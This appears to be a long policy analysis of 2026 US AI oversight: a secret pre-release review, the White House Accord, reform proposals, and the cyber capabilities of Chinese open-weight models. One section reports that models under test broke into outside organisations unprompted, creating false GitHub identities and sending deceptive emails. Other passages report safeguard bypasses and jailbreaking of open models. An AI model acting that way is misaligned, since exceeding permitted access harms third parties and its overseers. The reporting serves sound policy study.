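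The order classifies the test but not the framework, which covers practical matters such as confidentiality and access. Many observers therefore expected the framework to be published. The official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

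Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the August meetings and spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives this account:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that its developer has not released the weights for download. It also has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks.
- The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
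- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, instead of a single office.
- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

If this is right, the US test is partly relative, like the European Union's, and shares its weakness as a measure of danger. It is better suited to an early review, because a model that only matches others already on sale adds little to what attackers can do. Officials with limited time should look first at models that can do more.

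The missing definitions are a bigger problem, because a developer cannot tell from "state-of-the-art" whether its model must be the best in the world, among the best five, or better than its own last model. Smaller companies in particular worry that customers may come to see reviewed models as "government-approved" and avoid unreviewed ones, including safe models from companies that were never invited to submit them (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

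Similarly, the exclusion of open models may spare their American developers the delay but also deny them the approval. It also leaves out the Chinese models that officials worry about most. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool" for those models.

The review could also create a new risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems holding sensitive details about models would become a target. A foreign intelligence service that broke into them might get information on several companies' unreleased models at once. Strict storage rules and access logs are a sensible response, even if one disagrees with the decision to keep the rules private.

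### Whether the review is voluntary

The review is legally voluntary. A president cannot create a licensing system by order alone, and Just Security points out that this order cites no statute that would allow one. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without such a statute. The order also sets no penalty for a developer that releases a model without consulting the government.

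The events of June make the legal answer less reassuring. By Sacks's account, the export controls followed Anthropic's refusal to repair or withdraw Fable 5. Two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the Anthropic case an implicit threat to every later developer. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, reached much the same view from the right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he described the order as a licensing system in practice and added that "nobody knows what the requirements are", including, he thought, the administration.

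OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). It had reasons to cooperate besides fear, since it was helping officials design the framework and wanted a predictable process for later models. Outsiders cannot tell whether fear or these other reasons led it to cooperate. A clearer test would be a developer refusing a review under the finished framework and releasing its model anyway, but there is no public record of this happening.

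Companies may also face pressure from the courts. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes a risk that the review could become a standard of care, the level of caution that the law expects of a reasonable company. If someone then used an unreviewed model to cause serious damage, the victims could argue that its developer was careless to skip the review. That possibility alone might lead a company to submit its models.

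So although the review is legally voluntary, calling it that is misleading about the choice a large American developer faces. The voluntary arrangement may even leave companies worse off than an open licensing law, which would normally contain a standard, a deadline and a way to appeal. By its own terms, Executive Order 14409 creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer cannot rely on it to challenge a long delay or an unfair result.

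The selection of trusted partners raises the same concern for everyone else. By August about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and the government had not published how it chose them. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which an administration secretly approves its own party's national committee as a partner before an election, but not the other party's. There is no sign that anyone has done this. But early access to a much better model is valuable, and if the list is secret, nobody could check for such favouritism.

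### A secret threshold compared with published export rules

Governments have long published thresholds while keeping their methods secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), policy consultant Michelle De Mooy makes the comparison with export controls. For decades, US export rules have stated encryption key lengths in bits and performance figures for computer hardware. Manufacturers can look up their products and learn what they must do, without the officials who wrote the rules having to explain how they break codes.

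The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have added an entry for AI model weights to the export rules, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5. Without that rule, the government had no published entry to apply to Fable 5 and relied on a private letter.

De Mooy wants officials to find a measure for AI that works like the bit length of an encryption key, so that a developer could predict before the end of a training run whether the government would want to review the model. This is harder for AI because an engineer chooses a key's length before writing the program, while a developer learns how well a model hacks only by testing it after at least some of the training. Even if the skill threshold were fully public, developers would have to guess until then whether a model would reach it.

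She deals with this by separating the decision to review a model from the judgment of whether it is dangerous. Developers would know to expect a review if their model crossed a public threshold for computation or some broad capability, but the review itself could use classified tests. She accepts that computation is a poor way to define risk, so she would add tests for dangerous skills, checks for major changes after training, and the power to update the criteria.

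Critics usually give too little attention to the reasons for secrecy. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the review's main use is to let the US government learn early what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both attack and defence, so a government would want to keep it private. There are other plausible reasons. If the test were published, a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail it. The tasks might also reveal which systems the NSA thinks are easy to break into or has already broken into. A rival government could use a precise threshold to work out how good its own models need to be before the United States would worry about them.

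These reasons strongly support keeping the tasks secret. They also give some support to hiding the exact passing score, though describing it in general terms would probably do little damage. AISI regularly reports how often named models complete its simulated attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish their definitions of dangerous skill. The US government could likewise state, for example, that its rule covers any model able to take over a small company's network without human help. There is no comparable security reason to withhold how long a review can be extended, who may appeal, or how officials pick partners.

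The Semafor columnist suggests a simpler explanation, that the government has little to hide because it has not yet worked out how to judge these models. That would fit Ball's complaint and make publication more useful, because outside researchers could point out mistakes while the rules are still easy to change. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. De Mooy adds that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, which would deprive the public of a source of information just as the government took on a larger role.

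### Models that reached outside systems during tests

The order is based entirely on the assumption that the danger comes from people who misuse a model. But during the summer, several developers reported that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had broken into other organisations' computers, although nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three intrusions by its own models, and Meta reported one in August. In some cases, a mistake in the test setup had given the model internet access. AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off key safeguards, recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included creating false identities on the programming site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports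 that AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents, and that researchers still did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets.

In September OpenAI apologised after its models got into Australian government websites in June. It paused training of its most advanced models until it had better safeguards, and on 28 September it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had not sufficiently balanced this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch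 with Trump* (2026).

These intrusions involved no malicious user, so the usual measures against misuse would not have prevented them. A threshold of cyber skill is still somewhat relevant, because a model has to be good at hacking before it can hack the wrong target. But the threshold cannot be used to predict what a model will do when a task is difficult and a way out is available.

These incidents also show that the review comes too late to prevent similar ones. Under the leaked framework, officials receive a model when it is nearly ready for sale. By then the developer has run it internally for weeks or months, and these models caused damage during that period. The rule limiting employees' access applies only during the review. To prevent such incidents, a government would have to examine how companies contain models during training and testing, well before anyone plans a release.

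### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The administration next addressed this problem more directly, but asked less of the companies. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. In the research literature, the term usually means only AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

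The Accord is one page long and describes four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* explains the first two, and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the audits and board reviews. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that officials and the companies set at a meeting on 3 December.

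| Layer | What the companies promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access | Process announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Examine the company's controls from outside | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
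| Board of directors | Review compliance through an independent committee | First meeting intended by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks, and also covers a model's behaviour during training. If its controls had existed and worked in the spring, they might have caught some of the intrusions.

The agreement's weakness is that nobody outside the companies can enforce it. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". The agreement seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, and nothing published gives the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force, a role in enforcing it. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors can start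 without the standards, but at first they will have to judge each company mostly against its own rules. The timetable announced in December includes no date for publishing an audit.

There is a case for starting this way. Companies can adopt internal controls in weeks, while Congress might need years to require them, and dates at least make a failure visible. Customers, investors and courts can also hold a company to its public promises later. The arrangement would be much stronger if the auditors reported to someone other than the company that pays them.

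The task force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is supposed to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by around the beginning of February. Clayton has said it will look at existing law and at what Congress could do. He has pointed to finance, where regulators and banks developed risk models together.

### Proposals for a better rule

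Few critics want the government to stop examining powerful models. They disagree about who should do it, whether the examiner should be able to block a release, and how much the public should see.

De Mooy starts by conceding that review before release is reasonable, since governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies for decades. Her complaint is about discretion. She would set a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Every review would end in one of five ways:

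- the developer may proceed;
- it may proceed on conditions;
- it may release the model to a limited group;
- it must wait for a fixed time while officials gather more evidence;
- it may not release the model, under a law that officials must name.

Officials would give written reasons, with secrets removed, and the developer could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

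The boldest provision allows a model to be released if the review runs out of time. This protects developers from indefinite delay, which Anthropic feared in June. But a slow or understaffed agency could let a harmful model through by missing the deadline. Officials can reduce that risk with a fixed extension, but only if they notice a reason to use one.

*The Economist* has argued for staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access later. Project Glasswing and the launch of GPT-5.6 both worked roughly like this. Staged release makes most sense for models' hacking abilities, because defenders can fix their systems before access widens. It helps less with biological risks, because hospitals cannot protect patients in advance against a weapon that does not yet exist. It also does not settle who should be in the first group, so it needs something like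 De Mooy's rules on access.

Other proposals would move the review to a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in the House, told Fortune that oversight of AI belongs "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security services. OpenAI's own plan, published in June just after the order, would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory for the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards, not approve or block a release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes Ball's approval of this idea. Ball thought that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian body was the way to keep tests from turning into licences, and that the order's secrecy made that shift more likely.

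OpenAI's plan does not make clear what happens if CAISI concludes that a model is too dangerous and its developer releases it anyway. The plan mentions accountability for companies that neglect their safety obligations, but does not specify what form it would take. The plan also suits OpenAI, which would get a government evaluation and keep the final decision on release. But a mandatory evaluation, even without the power to block a release, is more than the June order requires.

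The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is a 269-page discussion draft. De Mooy describes it as an attempt to supply the accountability that the order lacks, by requiring transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the 2023 order, with the same weaknesses. When the draft appeared, most of the dispute was about another part, which would override state laws.

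In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball proposes letting private organisations do much of the work of checking companies' claims about safety. He wrote it after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and he took the model's hacking ability as proof that the government could not leave the industry alone. He also rejected the two most forceful alternatives. If the Pentagon took over the leading laboratories, he argued, it would lose access to private capital and to the foreign researchers who make up as much as half of their research staff. He argued that a licensing agency like the one for new drugs would have to understand every risk of a technology that people use for almost everything, and would face political pressure from both the industry and its opponents.

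Private checkers could probably hire experts faster than the government and pay them more. They would also spread power among several bodies. The usual objection is that a checker is paid by the companies it checks and may lose business if it is strict. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high grades to bad mortgage securities. A public body could reduce the conflict by choosing the checker for each company, or by withdrawing approval from checkers that miss serious faults. The Accord's auditors will be an early trial of private checking without such supervision.

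In the spring, Ball and Kevin Frazier had also proposed a smaller step, in which companies would agree to share models with CAISI a few weeks before release if the models had important new skills. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, liked this idea because it needed no new law, and warned that any mandatory control point would eventually become a political tool. The export-control order a few weeks later gave that warning some support, but it also suggests that a purely voluntary system doesn't prevent political misuse if the government has a stronger power in reserve.

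The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president an explicit power to restrict a model, because it considers a defined power safer than an improvised one. The restriction would be temporary, the administration would have to disclose it, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. If such a law had been in force in June, the government could have suspended Fable 5 while it investigated, but would have had to explain why.

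*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes hazard levels modelled on nuclear and biosafety rules. Biological laboratories already assign more dangerous organisms to higher levels, which require stricter containment. Anthropic took the name of its AI Safety Levels from the same system. Hazard levels address the complaint that the current threshold is all or nothing, since a moderately dangerous model would get moderate precautions. They also apply inside AI laboratories, so they could cover the period in which the testing incidents happened. Assigning a level is difficult because a model, unlike a known virus that stays much the same from year to year, can move up a level when someone gives it better tools or more computing time.

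Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who both sit with the Democrats in Congress, go furthest by proposing a ban on superintelligent AI, in the narrow sense of the term. The dual-use argument gives this limited support, because a ban would give up all the benefits, including medical research and better defences against hackers. Supporters can reply that if people might lose control of such a system, nobody can put an upper limit on the possible harm. This argument is mainly about how a future model would behave, so testing whether today's models help criminals will not settle it.

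### What Congress could pass

The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will be more open to such laws than the last. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks they can probably get them, since several Republican senators have led efforts to regulate AI and almost 80% of Republican voters want safety rules to stay even if they slow development.

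Trump, who has ruled out federal regulation of AI, could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects a strong general law to fail at this point or survive only in a very weak form. He sees better prospects for narrower measures that both parties like, such as protecting model weights from Chinese spies, and possibly for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report serious incidents to Congress. None of these would replace the secret threshold, though lawmakers would at least learn from mandatory incident reports what happens to models before the government's 30 days begin.

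## Open-weight models and the limits of restriction

Filters, vetting and government review work only while the developer controls the model. A developer who publishes the model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can then download them, change them and run the model in private. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, and the US review of new models reportedly excludes open models. In August 2026 one of those companies, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3. Anthropic says GLM-5.3 builds software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld less than five months earlier.

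### What a developer gives up

Open weights have benefits, several of which appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A bank, for example, can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. It can adapt the model to its own work, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that no other company can change or discontinue. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

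Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, ban a user, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The model keeps the refusals it was trained to give, but anyone who has the weights can train them away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Publishing a model's weights is permanent, which changes the calculation of expected harm. In the invented example from earlier, a model without safeguards adds $2 billion of expected harm a year, and a filter stops 90% of it. If the developer keeps the weights and withdraws the model after six months, the added harm totals $0.1 billion. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove the filter, and the harm continues at up to $2 billion a year until defences improve.

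Once one open-weight model can do something dangerous, a second model with the same skill adds very little marginal uplift, because attackers already have the first. Nearly all the added harm therefore comes from the first release at each level of skill, and every later developer can truthfully argue that its own release changes almost nothing.

### The American judgement of 2024

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. A ban would have made the question harder to answer, since researchers need access to open models to study their risks.

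NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence on particular risks, set a threshold for each, and consider action, such as restricting the release of weights, when a model crossed one. It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

Its most useful idea was the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a skill and an open model matching it. Restricting open weights works best during that time, because afterwards it may be impossible to withdraw the skill. Officials could use the best closed models as an early warning of what open models would soon be able to do.

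Waiting was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, when studies had found that language models added little to what people could already find on the internet. But the plan depended on other countries cooperating, as NTIA acknowledged, and that has become its main weakness. Even with perfect thresholds, the US government could not have ordered a company in Beijing to keep its weights private.

### How far behind the open models are

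Testers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model that scores about the same as a new open one and counting the months between their release dates. The British and American testing bodies, AISI and CAISI, have done this for Chinese models. So has the research group Epoch AI, whose estimates appear in *Open-weight models*.

| Open model | Skill tested | Closed model with similar results | Gap | Tester |
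|---|---|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Overall | Not named | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
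| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Combined cyber index | Not named | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI thinks the gap in cyber skill between open and closed models has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the gap widened slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The safest reading is that open models have stayed a few months behind while both improved quickly. A few months is a substantial difference at this pace. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a gap of four to seven months means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model can.

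The lower price of open-weight models narrows their practical gap with closed models. A long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a weaker model can afford many more attempts, but extra attempts don't help with a step the model cannot do at all.

How Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, compares with other models depends heavily on the test. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together in July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos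 Preview averaged 22.

Kimi K3 did far worse at writing exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In 41 tasks it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. The security firm Irregular also found Kimi K3 more reliable than earlier open models at long attacks, but the firm's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records no verified success on its hardest set of challenges. There seems to be no comparable public test of the cyber skills of Alibaba's Qwen models.

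Within weeks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same exploit-writing benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, against 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai achieved this improvement purely by training GLM-5.2 further, and some of that training rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The company had not expected the model's exploit-writing to improve so much.

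### Anthropic's forecast and what appeared

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release the models without adequate safeguards. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about three months before the predicted period began on 2 December.

In Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that open-weight models with advanced cyber capabilities "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

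So the forecast was too cautious about the first open model of this kind. It is harder to say whether "many" companies now have one. OpenAI and Z.ai do, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers and legislators fear open ones, so its comparison needs outside support. Epoch AI's index only partly supports it. The index's lag of six to seven months, counted back from GLM-5.3's release, leads to January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. That would make GLM-5.3 the weaker model. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results could both be right if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits but more ordinary at other cyber work.

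The best independent evidence comes from an experiment on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of security fixes before the fixes reach users, and attackers can study that code in the meantime. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out. The model built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

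Ament and colleagues had tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker, but they spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, blocked the work. With 753 billion parameters, the model is too large for an ordinary home computer, so many users have to rent access from a host, which could in principle refuse suspicious requests.

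### Whether a few months are worth buying

If attackers can soon get a skill for free, restricting closed models may burden only people who obey the rules. The June export order is the clearest example. In Anthropic's own tests, the open model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that had alarmed officials. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai makes a version of this argument for its own product, claiming that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not only a few closed-model companies.

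There is at least one good case for open-weight models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaint that limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open models with the guardrails removed.

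Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap. AISI calls it "preparation time", during which trusted defenders can use the best closed models to repair software before attackers have anything similar. In an editorial carried by Mint, *The Economist*, which favours staged release, considers a permanent block unworkable and thinks the obstacles facing Chinese developers provide a delay of "months, or a year at most".

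The invented example suggests that each side can be right at a different time. Suppose an equally capable open model appears five months after the closed one. During those months, the closed model's filter prevents $0.75 billion of harm and costs honest users $0.19 billion. Once attackers switch to the open model, the filter prevents almost no harm but still costs $0.45 billion a year, so the developer should loosen it. If defenders used the five months to make repairs that cut the damage from later attacks by a quarter, those repairs would save $0.5 billion a year even after the filter stopped working.

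It is doubtful how much defenders gained from their head start over open models in 2026, which lasted from April to about the end of August. By early November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, so the head start was probably more useful to large companies that repair their own code. A head start also cannot close the gap that the Firefox experiment exploited. To address that gap, Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but that may still be too slow when a model needs only 12 hours.

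The capabilities that companies restrict also keep advancing. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one would reach similar skill between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate of the gap cannot be used to predict whether open-weight developers will match the largest recent jumps in capability, so the wait could be longer.

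### What the attacks of autumn 2026 suggest

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public sign of disaster. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word. He expects an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software, with more attacks but no sudden collapse.

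A rise in disclosures is weak evidence for either side, since defenders with closed models report flaws too. Attacks are stronger evidence. The House committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August researchers found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

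These cases support the claim that attackers will use open models when they can. They provide less evidence about the value of withholding a model like Mythos Preview, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro was well behind the frontier in official tests. If the South Korean attacker needed nothing better, many targets are so weakly defended that a head start on fixing rare, difficult flaws would not have protected them.

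Researchers could test this directly by running each new open model against two versions of the same programs, one from before the head start and one from after it. If the model breaks the old versions but fails on the new ones, the months of restricted access prevented real attacks. If it breaks both about equally often, defenders lost the use of a good model for little benefit. It would also help to know how many attackers gave up after meeting a closed model's safeguards instead of switching to an open one. That number would be harder to get, though AI companies and police could partly reconstruct it from banned accounts and seized computers.

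Buying time, like staged release, helps less in biology, though governments could use the extra months to tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

### American responses to Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, showing that 60% of its American use in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30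 times as much for the same amount of text.

The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems.

The investigation mixes two dangers that need different remedies. The first is that a Chinese model might harm the company using it, through hidden behaviour or dependence on a supplier that later raises its prices. Bans on government use address this danger, although Uren calls the evidence for hidden behaviour "a bit handwavy" and notes that DoorDash, the third company in the investigation, already treats everything its models produce as untrusted. The second is that criminals, who are unaffected by a rule about federal contractors,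 will use the model against somebody else.

The chairmen's plan for an American alternative sharpens the conflict. They propose a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This would reduce dependence on China, and an American open model that only matched GLM-5.3 would add little to what attackers can do. But if the initiative brought open models closer to the frontier, defenders would have less time to prepare. A separate bill advancing in Congress in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

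The US government has also tried to slow Chinese developers. In a joint advisory in September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The House committee says that developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the American models' answers. If distillation explains most of China's progress, stopping it would widen the gap and give defenders more time. Sources familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters in November that distillation was only one of several factors. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's improvement to practice on training tasks, which fits that view, but the company has not disclosed the model's training data.

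Export law can do little about weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The obvious candidates come before release, when a developer buys chips, rents computing power abroad, or uses other companies' models. The November rule on renting advanced chips in foreign data centres applies to the second. Even at these points, controls will work only partly. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 when it was already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

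A contributor to Tech Policy Press rejects banning open models but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. Any review of those risks would have to happen before release, while the developer can still change its plans. Z.ai voluntarily did something similar when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. That was a welcome precedent, but the delay was short, since maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.

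### Limits that China may set itself

The biggest change to the supply of open models could come from the Chinese government. In July 2026 Business Standard described reports that China's Commerce Ministry had met technology companies to discuss whether and how to restrict exports of their best models. Chinese legal scholars had also worked on a possible law that might let the government limit frontier systems to domestic release or block their public release entirely. Officials had already told Moonshot to get approval before accepting foreign venture capital.

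It is unclear whether Chinese officials mainly fear misuse or want to keep a commercial advantage. Cheap open models have helped China abroad, so a willingness to lose that benefit might suggest that the security worry is genuine. But some developers have begun to charge for what they used to give away. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed.

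Chinese export limits would probably do more than any American measure to lengthen the gap for attackers outside China. They would also cut off American companies that build on Chinese models and leave the Chinese state with AI capabilities that foreign defenders could not examine. They would come too late for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, whose weights people outside China have already downloaded.

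## The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and are keeping the details secret. A mathematical result is even harder to contain than published model weights because a person can memorize a proof.

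The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the newest US encryption standards, and neither company considers them an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries. They also left unclear whether both had found the same weaknesses.

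### What public-key cryptography protects

The padlock in a web browser means that the user's device has set up a secure connection and that anyone who intercepts the data will see gibberish (Ben-Sasson, 2026, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*). Public-key cryptography lets strangers set up such a connection. Each party has a public key, which anyone may see, and a matching private key, which it keeps secret. With these keys, two computers can agree on a secret code for their messages. A bank or software company can also sign data so that others can check who sent it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Agency Publishes Post-Quantum Guidance For Firms*, an attacker who broke these algorithms could read stored messages and forge signatures to impersonate the owner of a key.

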